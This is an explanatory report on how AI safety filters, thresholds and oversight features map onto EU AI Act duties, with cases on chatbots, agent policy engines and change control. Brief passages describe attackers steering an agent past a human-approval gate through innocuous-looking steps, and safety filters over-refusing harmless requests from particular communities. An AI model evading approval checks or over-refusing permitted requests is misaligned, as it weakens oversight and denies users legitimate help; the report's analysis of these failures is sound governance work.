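# Matching AI Safety Mechanisms to Legal Duties: Specifications, Threshold Changes and Accountable Deployment

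## Duties, mechanisms, thresholds and evidence

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. A duty is something that a law, a regulator's condition or a signed code requires of a named party. Duties are usually worded broadly. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness in the systems it classes as high-risk. Engineers try to meet these duties with safety mechanisms, the technical parts of a system that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, monitors that raise alarms, logs and override controls. These mechanisms depend on numerical settings. A filter may refuse any request that scores above 0.5, for example, a threshold that no statute specifies.

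Someone has to match safety mechanisms to legal duties, and the law gives little help. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, compares risk-based AI rules across jurisdictions and finds that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explains how to verify it.

The question of who is accountable for the result predates the AI Act. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from Google, described companies that struggled to spot the harms of their own systems before release and could not trace problems to their source afterwards. Outside auditors tended to arrive after the damage and could examine only a system's outputs, because companies often guard their models and training data as trade secrets. The team proposed internal audits, in which employees check a product against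 the company's declared principles before launch and keep records of the process. They argued that ordinary quality control was not enough, since a power plant can run reliably while it pollutes. They also conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

### From a duty to a person who answers for it

Suppose a company runs a public chat assistant and has a legal duty to make it appropriately robust against misuse. The company first needs an engineering specification, which states what a mechanism must do and under what conditions, precisely enough to test. The specification might require the assistant to refuse at least 90% of requests for help with fraud in English, French and German, including requests reworded to avoid refusal. The mechanism is a filter that scores each request, and the safety threshold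 is the score at which it refuses. The company tests the filter and records the result, along with the filter's version, the threshold and the reasons for both. A named person signs the record and is accountable if something goes wrong. A mapping states how the duty connects to the specification, the mechanism and the evidence that the mechanism works. An outsider can use it to find which test covers a legal duty, or which duty a number in the code serves.

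The chain can break at the first step, where engineers and lawyers interpret the legal duty differently. According to *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), an engineer assessing robustness looks for a benchmark (a standard set of test items) and a numerical cut-off, while a lawyer reading the same legal article thinks about obligations and the state of the art. The paper adds that neither can easily verify the other's work. Software tools may narrow the gap, but *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), which evaluates one such tool, still describes translating law into software requirements as largely manual and error-prone.

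A system can also pass a test that does not measure what the duty requires. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, examined a company's system for writing marketing text. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs. They then ran 150 probes designed to elicit claims that were technically true but deceptive, and the filter let through 34% of the misleading claims. The 99.2% figure, though accurate, does not measure compliance with a duty to avoid misleading the public.

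Sometimes a safety mechanism prevents one harm but causes another. Buscemi and colleagues tested a customer chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias, using more than a hundred scenarios sketched by the bank's customer service staff. They found no overt discrimination, which they credited to the chatbot's safety filters. But the filters refused some requests tied to particular communities as inappropriate while allowing equivalent requests from other communities. Nobody had designed the test to find this, and counting the harmful outputs blocked would not have revealed it.

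Then there is the step from the test to the world. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for taking it: enough test items to tell signal from noise, test inputs that resemble real use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular items in the test. The first is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, and a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, without seeing any harm. The odds in favour of the worse rate then shift by a factor of

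[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77,

which is close to learning nothing. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts rather than once in 200, the same clean result cuts the odds about fourteenfold. The number of clean prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate, so a tenfold cut that takes 458 prompts at one in 100 takes roughly 460,000 at one in 100,000. A clean test is therefore good evidence about common harms and very weak evidence about rare ones, which include many of the worst. More prompts do nothing for the other two conditions.

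Failures in record-keeping are harder to notice. Paul and Nandy also audited an advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing it, and over six weeks the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Staff also edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times in eight weeks. The software logged each edit, but none triggered a compliance review. The company lacked change control, a procedure that sets out who may alter a system or a threshold, on what evidence, and whom they must tell. Raji and colleagues took their model for change control from medical devices, where US law requires manufacturers to follow documented design controls and keep a design history file that covers every change.

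The chain ends with a person, and putting that person's name on a form is not enough. The same company had people reviewing the chatbot's answers, but they read only 50 a day, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy calculated that this was far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence.

### A threshold is a choice between two errors

Suppose the invented chat assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The company can run its filter at a strict setting, A, or a looser one, B.

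| | Setting A | Setting B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Requests handled correctly | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

By the last row, using no filter is best. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

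Moving from setting B to setting A catches 15 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Blocking that many harmless requests looks excessive if the harmful ones are for crude insults, but may look justified if they are for help with a biological weapon. The test provides the numbers in the table but cannot determine which setting is "appropriate". Someone must have the authority to decide, and the duty is not met until that person has done so and given reasons.

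Once someone has stated the relative cost of the two errors, the rest is calculation. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) sets out the derivation for software that helps to allocate donated kidneys, and it carries over to the filter. Let a wrongful block cost 1 and a missed harmful request cost β. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p and allowing it has an expected cost of βp. Blocking is the cheaper course when

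p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

If a miss is half as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should act at a probability of two-thirds. If a miss is 600 times as bad, it should act at about 0.17%. The formula assumes that the score is a trustworthy probability. It also assumes that a single number, β, can express the relative harm of the two errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not take this for granted, because in medicine such a number implies that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which many people reject.

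Developers often accept a default threshold instead of choosing one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, reports that filters commonly act at a score of 0.5. Two widely used filters performed best near 0.1, while a third barely responded to changes in the threshold and flagged too much at nearly any setting. These results depend on the choice of measure, the F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms by a fixed rule and doesn't show which error a filter is making. Raji and colleagues call the ranking of the two errors "a question about values", and developers who accept a default adopt a ranking without considering that question.

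Paul and Nandy would make the provider declare its required pass rate and show how it was derived. The rate is either an outside minimum for the field or the robustness the provider claimed in its documentation minus a stated tolerance, whichever is higher. All three inputs go into the record, where an assessor can contest them. The choice of threshold is then visible but can still be a poor one, because a provider that claims low robustness and states a large tolerance has to meet only the outside minimum, and for many uses nobody has yet agreed what that minimum is.

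### Thresholds that start an obligation

A different kind of threshold sits outside the mechanism and determines who owes a duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats such thresholds as the standard way to match obligations to the parties that should bear them, much as US record-keeping rules exempt businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue. For AI, lawmakers have often used the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Computation is only a proxy for danger, and the report describes any workable threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured.

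Capability thresholds are tied more directly to danger. Each specifies the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. They appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most advanced models set out which abilities they treat as dangerous and how they will respond. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), reaching such a threshold can oblige a developer to pause a release or tighten its information security, but the definitions remain largely qualitative.

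An outsider with access can rerun a filter at a given threshold, such as 0.5, and count the errors. Capability thresholds are harder to check because typical wording, such as "meaningful help" to an attacker, requires a judgement, and whoever makes it also decides whether the obligation begins. Changing a filter's threshold alters how many requests it blocks, whereas raising a capability threshold can remove the need to have the filter.

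### Forms of proof

Companies often use three formal devices to show that they have done enough. EU product law uses conformity assessment, which the AI Act defines, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The Act's duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In most cases the provider may carry out the assessment itself, but an outside body must assess certain systems. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring performance.

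A harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, can make the assessment easier. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Companies may also prove compliance by other means. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe procedure, such as how to choose and document a measure, but to let the provider decide what level is acceptable. If they are right, following the standard would not settle the choice between A and B.

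A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) ties it to "a given application in a given environment". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim might be that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. The evidence would be failed attempts under test, and the argument would explain why those attempts should have succeeded if the model had the ability. Engineers developed the method for aircraft and nuclear plants, which they build to a specification. AI developers, as Lee and colleagues point out, discover many of a system's abilities only after training, and a supplier may update the underlying model without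 telling the company that wrote the safety case.

### What a prototype leaves undecided

A prototype shows that a mechanism can do a task under its test conditions. Accountable deployment is real-world use in which a named party must show that the system is safe enough, report failures and bear the consequences. Much of the difference between a prototype and accountable deployment is unrelated to the mechanism.

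The first consideration is the conditions in which a system is used. Buscemi and colleagues tested a product from Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Results in English, Italian and French differed so much that a test in only one language would have been misleading. The testers also had no data protection experts available, so they had to assume what the right answers were. Raji and colleagues note that designers work from an idealised picture of their system, and that real users and data depart from it.

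Responsibility, monitoring and reporting require separate decisions about who may switch the system off, how many outputs someone reads each week, and which failures go to a regulator and how fast. The Luxembourg bank tried to reduce its chatbot's wrongful refusals while keeping the safety filters. It handled the fix internally, which is consistent with the AI Act because the Act reserves formal reporting for serious incidents and systemic monitoring.

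Redress is the easiest to forget, because it concerns people who are counted only as errors in a test. At setting B, the hypothetical assistant turns away 1,000 people who asked for nothing harmful. The test result does not determine whether the company explains the refusal, lets them appeal to a human, or compensates them for any loss it caused.

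## The EU AI Act's high-risk duties turned into checks

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it has a safety function in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets out how its provider must organise the work. After a postponement in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

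| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A process, running through the system's whole life, to find risks, reduce them and judge whether the remainder is acceptable | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible | How representative is sufficient |
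| 11, technical documentation | A file, complete before release and kept current, showing how the system complies | How much evidence is enough |
| 12, records | Automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime | Which events to log, for most systems |
| 13, transparency | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, including tested accuracy and known limits | How much explanation a deployer needs |
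| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | How to measure "effectively" |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" of each, held consistently through the system's life | The level, and the measure |
| 17, quality management | Written procedures for testing, managing changes, monitoring and reporting, with named responsibilities | How strict the procedures must be for a company of a given size |

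Article 9 comes closest to requiring a number. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. They choose these themselves, but must do so before testing. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested, which reveals part of that choice. An employer can use those figures to compare two hiring tools only if both providers picked the same measure, which the Act does not require.

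Article 17 requires change control in the form of provider procedures for managing modifications. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4).

### Eleven requirements and 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company needs to check to comply. Buscemi and Deckenbrunnen, who also worked on *MARLA*, wrote it with researchers from a Swedish institute.

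The team first sorted the Act's duties into eleven requirements. Seven follow the non-binding ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group wrote before the Act. The other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The team then split the eleven into 48 sub-requirements and looked for sources that describe how organisations already do such things, including international standards, the EU's data protection law and a manual for auditors. From these sources, it derived 66 methods for checking compliance.

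Each method is labelled as either a control or a test. A control confirms that a procedure, document or safeguard exists, while a test measures how the system behaves under stated conditions. Each method is also labelled by its target, which can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. For example, checking that staff can open only the data their role requires is a control on processes, and checking that a model's confidence matches its results is a test of the model.

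Of the 66 methods, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Five of the tests cover robustness, and none cover human oversight, accountability, quality management or record-keeping. Buscemi and colleagues regard the two kinds of check as complementary, since controls establish who is responsible and tests supply empirical evidence. An assessor could complete most of the checks by reading documents and interviewing staff. That is reasonable for Articles 11 and 17, which are about documents and organisation. The shortage of tests matters more where a duty concerns an effect, such as Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective.

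### Human oversight and robustness, from text to method

Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely.

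Buscemi and colleagues turn Article 14 into seven controls. For four of them, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time, that supervisors can intervene, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and that tamper-evident logs record what the system did. The other three cover consent, user preferences and the ability to switch AI features on or off. Article 14 does not call for these three, which protect the person using a product, because it is about the person supervising it. None of the seven controls addresses automation bias, although Article 14 calls for a check on it.

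A simple test for automation bias is to plant recommendations known to be wrong and measure how many the supervisor rejects. Suppose a system recommends loan decisions, 98% of them correctly, and a supervisor approves or rejects each one. Out of 1,000 recommendations, a perfect supervisor approves 980, one who catches half the errors approves 990, and one who never reads them approves all 1,000. The approval log is a poor way to tell these supervisors apart, because the differences are small and nobody reading it knows which recommendations were wrong. If the provider plants 50 wrong recommendations in a rehearsal and the supervisor rejects 20, the catch rate is 40%, which the provider can compare with a threshold it set beforehand. Someone still has to decide whether 40% is "effective", but they have a measured rate to discuss.

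The methods for Article 15 are closer to engineering. An assessor looks for stress tests under extreme loads and for monitoring of drift, which occurs when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Another method is to inject faults in a setting that resembles real operation. Red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, covers the Act's requirement for resistance to manipulation. Two controls confirm that backup components exist and that a human can take over after a failure.

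Several of these tests, as worded, establish only that some testing took place. The assessor examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted", so a company whose red team broke the system at every attempt could still pass. The only method listed under accuracy is calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its results. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but wrong 40% of the time. Performance figures appear under technical documentation, where the assessor checks that the provider has compiled them and can trace them to requirements and risks.

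Buscemi and colleagues intentionally set no pass mark for any method. They offer a common structure for others to fill in for their own sector, and they accept that others might reasonably break the duties down differently. The mapping links a duty to a type of evidence, but the company still has to write the engineering specification.

### The Scania case

Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system they were analysing with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. The system monitors messages between a vehicle's electronic components and flags patterns that suggest a cyberattack. Scania's engineers can see why it flagged a message, and it is designed to run in real time inside the vehicle.

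The case shows that engineers can write something specific for most entries on the list. For stress testing, the team ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic. For red teaming, it used synthetic attacks, including tampering with the protocol that synchronizes the components' clocks. Low-confidence detections raise an alert that a person must verify.

It does not show that the system met any of the duties. The published results are partial and include no detection rate, false alarm rate or pass mark. Many entries are instructions for later, such as ensuring a fallback mode or defining who may authorise deployment and changes. According to the entry for manual override, engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and relabel them "during development". Article 14 covers oversight during use, and the person on hand in a moving truck is the driver, who cannot relabel network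 traffic.

One entry in the mapping, filed under user autonomy, proposes letting vehicle users or fleet operators adjust alert sensitivity as long as core safety monitoring stays on. A fleet manager tired of false alarms could then change the alert threshold to reduce them at the risk of missing more attacks, even though the provider is supposed to choose and justify that tradeoff. Another entry calls for logs of who changed what, when and why. These would help an investigator, but they do not settle whether Scania or the fleet manager is responsible for a missed attack.

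The case study treats the detector as a high-risk system and applies the Act's articles to it directly, which is also legally doubtful. Vehicles belong to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which covers products with their own approval laws. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, AI systems in this group are for most purposes not directly subject to the Act. The sector's own laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Buscemi and colleagues deliberately left out vehicle safety standards to keep their method general, so the case study gives little indication of what a truck maker would have to prove to an approval authority.

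### When a logged approval passes for oversight

A software feature does not by itself prove that a company has met an article of the Act, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats one as proof of human oversight. The paper is about AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as database queries and emails. It starts from the sound observation that reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing the first and then the second may leak data, which inspecting either step alone would not reveal.

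They propose a policy engine, a program outside the agent that examines each proposed action in the light of everything the agent has done so far. Each rule in the engine returns a score, π, between 0 and 1 for the probability that the action breaks it. The engine then combines the scores of all n rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten rules each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the engine allows the action, blocks it or pauses the agent. The formula gives a true probability only if the rules are independent and each score is accurate. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in the existing product indicate severity and that nobody has yet checked them against actual violations.

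One rule requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes an action that reaches outside the organisation. The engine pauses the agent, shows a responsible person the relevant history, waits for an answer and logs it. Kaptein and colleagues call this kind of pause "a direct implementation" of Article 14 and the logged override "precisely" the oversight that the Act envisions. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the engine. The paper reports no experiments.

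The approval step covers part of Article 14. A person can reject the proposed action, and the agent cannot continue until someone answers, provided it cannot bypass the engine. But the reviewer cannot use the step to reverse what the agent has already done, and can intervene only when the engine pauses for approval. The step also does not ensure that the reviewer understands the agent's capabilities and limits. The history on the screen may help, but competence comes mostly from selection and training, which Article 26 makes the deployer's responsibility. The step does not address automation bias either, and a reviewer who has approved two hundred requests without incident will expect the next one to be fine.

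The rule is even weaker as Kaptein and colleagues write it. An outside action breaks it only if the agent's history for that task contains no approval at all. Taken literally, this means that once a manager approves one harmless email, the rule also allows the next one, whatever it contains. The organisation would need a different rule to catch a harmful email.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer facing "a wall of context under time pressure" may be a rubber stamp, that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review, and that an attacker can steer an agent to the approval point through steps that each look innocent. They also write that sending every action to a human would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. But it would not be enough to satisfy the letter either, because the article's text includes understanding the system and resisting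 automation bias. The log is good evidence that someone approved an action, but to show that the oversight was effective, a company would need something like the planted-error test, along with records of who the reviewers were, how they were trained and how long they spent on each decision.

The engine more plausibly helps with change control. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only flags violations, and comparing the results with past agent activity before letting the rule block anything. The log records which version of the rules was in force at each step, so an auditor with access can reproduce a decision. This record also makes unannounced rule changes easier to find.

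### The missing middle layer

A technical standard is supposed to turn a statutory word like "effectively" into something testable, such as a planted-error test with a pass mark. The Commission requests the standard, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, drafts it. The draft uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so that a company can tell which parts it must follow. An annex maps the clauses to the legal provisions they are meant to cover, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping. National standards bodies then comment and vote. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains the presumption of conformity.

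For the AI Act, this layer is mostly empty. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, as European Parliament Research recounts. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, and they missed that one as well. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The rest are still in development. (For general-purpose models, the Commission has requested no standards and points providers to a code of practice.)

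EN 18286 covers Article 17, the only article named in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The announcement lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging as areas for the wider set of standards. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a provider no presumption that its system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness or human oversight. The standard's legal effect is unclear even for Article 17, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15. A provider relying on the standard should read the terms on which the Commission cited it.

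The October 2025 draft, available through CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on responsibilities, validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Under that definition, a company that wants to move a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 needs a sound procedure for the change and must follow it. Articles 9 and 15 govern whether 0.7 is safe enough, but the standards for those articles do not exist yet.

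### Whether the delay helps

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for AI built into products by a year.

In the recitals, EU lawmakers justify the later start by explaining that standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This reasoning is reasonable. Without a standard, a small company must decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means, pay for the tests and then wait to learn whether a regulator agrees. If it needs an outside body to assess its system and none is ready, it cannot comply at all. Buscemi and colleagues worry that the same legal duty could lead to materially different checks in different companies and countries,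 and starting before the standards were ready would have made that more likely.

The delay leaves the people whom these systems judge without the protection that Articles 9 to 15 would have given from August 2026, including anyone a hiring tool turns down in early 2027. Sixteen months in which the duties bind no one are hard to reconcile with the recitals' claim that the amendment's measures leave the level of protection intact. Buscemi and colleagues describe the Act's expectations as becoming more precise as companies and regulators gain experience of applying it, and the delay postpones that experience.

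How much the postponement helps depends on when the other standards arrive. The first came fourteen months after the extended deadline, leaving less than fourteen months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Providers need part of that time to redesign and retest their products. If the standards on risk management and robustness are delayed again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026. The argument for waiting is strong where the law requires an outside assessment that nobody can yet perform, but weak for logging or written test records, which competent engineers can produce without a European standard.

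The amendment changed some rules related to the duties as well as the duties' dates. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified form of quality management, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, which does not strengthen an overseer's position under Article 14. The definition of a safety component now depends on the purpose that the provider declares, so how a provider describes its product helps determine whether the duties apply to it. The National Law Review nonetheless advises organisations not to read the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe.

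### Who should settle questions of rights

Some of the open terms in these articles concern fundamental rights as well as engineering. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. A standard could specify how to measure that gap. If it also set three percentage points as an acceptable gap, the technical committee that wrote it would have decided how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

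CEN-CENELEC argue that harmonised standards create legal certainty, turn regulation into usable engineering practice and support a common European approach. Somebody has to choose a number, and without a standard each provider sets its own, usually in private. A draft standard at least goes through consultation and a vote. The Commission can decline to cite it, and no provider has to follow it.

Critics doubt that the process for developing AI standards is open enough to be relied on this heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the European Commission's reply to the inquiry, the group was concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the point about transparency in *Commission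 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness would not resolve the more basic objection that job applicants do not elect standards committees and have no ready way to contest what the committees decide.

The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, but its procedure for consulting the people affected is in an "informative" annex, so a provider can skip the procedure and still conform to the standard.

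If the standards prescribe only procedure and no numbers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect for accuracy, the provider will choose the acceptable gap, not a court or a parliament, and a rejected applicant can challenge it only once the tool is in use. It would be better for the standards to specify how every provider measures and discloses the gap, and for a public authority to set the limit. The Commission could do this under Article 41 of the Act, which allows it to write "common specifications" where standards are late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights.

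## Two research prototypes with built-in limits on change

After a provider sets its thresholds and completes a conformity assessment, it will eventually want to change something because incoming data shift, a regulator reinterprets a rule or users complain about false alarms. Under the AI Act, only a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Two research prototypes, one for lenders and one for hospitals, try to enforce a similar boundary in software by limiting what can change at all.

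### When a change requires a new assessment

According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, a change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification, though the system must still comply afterwards.

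Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exemption does not cover systems that change only when someone updates them, so their providers have to rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes but sets no required level of detail for the plan.

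A provider that plans for many changes at the start can need fewer reassessments later, but it has more to test before release. The choice also affects customers, because under Article 25 a customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

### Why the test is hard to apply

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the original assessment anticipated all of these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its performance across demographic groups.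 Or it might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data.

The difficulty comes partly from the Act's open wording. Since Article 15 sets no figure for accuracy, nobody can say exactly how far accuracy must move before a change affects compliance. Schnurr recommends guidance that lists changes that affect compliance and changes that do not, as existing guidance on medical device software does. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines. Schnurr, whose paper drew on support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the test.

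An update to one product can also cause harm in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system estimates patients' surgical risk and another vendor's ward monitor sets its alarm threshold from that estimate. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not substantial. But the ward monitor now receives scores outside the range on which its vendor tested it, and its performance may get worse even though nobody changed it.

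Sometimes several parties change the same system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an emergency department triage system that the provider retrained overnight for about a month and that hospital engineers also modified without the provider's direct oversight. The system's accuracy was stable and the provider insisted it was still the same system, but many clinicians thought it needed a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, the new fairness limits and explanations that the provider added made it a different system unless the provider had planned for them.

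Even a lawful update can mislead the people who rely on a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives an invented example in which doctors have used a stroke triage system for eight months when new scanner software alters the images it receives. The provider retrains the model and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the original assessment still covers the update. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and more of its borderline recommendations flip. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre. The provider can show that the system complied, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

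Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for notifying users that is lower than the one for reassessment. The provider records a set of measurements at launch, m(t₀), and repeats them after each update. It notifies users when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ is the distance between the two sets of measurements, such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a limit suited to the context. The comparison is always with the launch version, so small changes in the same direction add up. If each update moves the total by 1 point and ε is 2.5, none looks important beside the version before it, but the third triggers a notice. The rule would catch the stroke update only if the provider had thought to measure recommendations for elderly patients separately. Schnurr suggests a comparable safeguard for the legal test, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial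 modification, but warns that it would add to the compliance burden.

AI agents can also change their behaviour without anyone updating them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's choice among documented tools as normal operation, as long as the original assessment covered it. If the agent updates its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from what it encounters in use, and the provider did not plan for this, the result may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is drift, in which an agent accumulates memory across sessions or combines its tools in ways nobody anticipated. Because an agent's behaviour also varies from one run to the next, the provider needs a record of the agent's memory, tools and rules at each point to distinguish normal variation from a real change and apply the legal test.

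Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so for Annex III systems their conclusion now applies from December 2027. They recommend, at a minimum, regular snapshots of the agent's state, monitoring against the assessed baseline, a drift threshold that triggers reassessment, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial.

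### A credit agent that can change only its instructions

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a design for lenders whose AI agents query registries, screen company owners and draft credit decisions. When a regulator reinterprets a rule, software searches for a suitable change to the agents and can adopt it automatically.

The underlying language model stays fixed. The software may change only the harness, which consists of the agents' written instructions, the logic for calling other programs, and the selection of "primitives", small named units that each do one job, such as checking who owns a company. Akhtyamov limits changes to the harness because a reviewer can read them line by line, test them and reverse them. Retraining a model alters a mass of numbers in ways that nobody can break down into separate, named changes.

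A change goes through four steps:

1. The software groups the errors that staff have found in the latest 500 cases.
2. It proposes small edits to address the most common ones, such as moving one threshold or removing one clause. If three rounds produce no acceptable edit, it may replace the whole primitive with another from a fixed library.
3. An admission gate tests each candidate on past cases, using the correct answers under the current rule.
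4. The gate logs the result, and only then can a successful candidate go into use.

The gate applies two tests. The first checks whether the candidate reduces the type of error that prompted it by more than chance would explain. Among n past cases in which that error is possible, let b be the number that the current version gets wrong and the candidate gets right, and let c be the number for which the reverse is true. The estimated improvement is

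g = (b − c) / n,

and the candidate passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for g is above zero. The second test covers every past case that the current version gets right. The candidate may get no more than 0.5% of them wrong.

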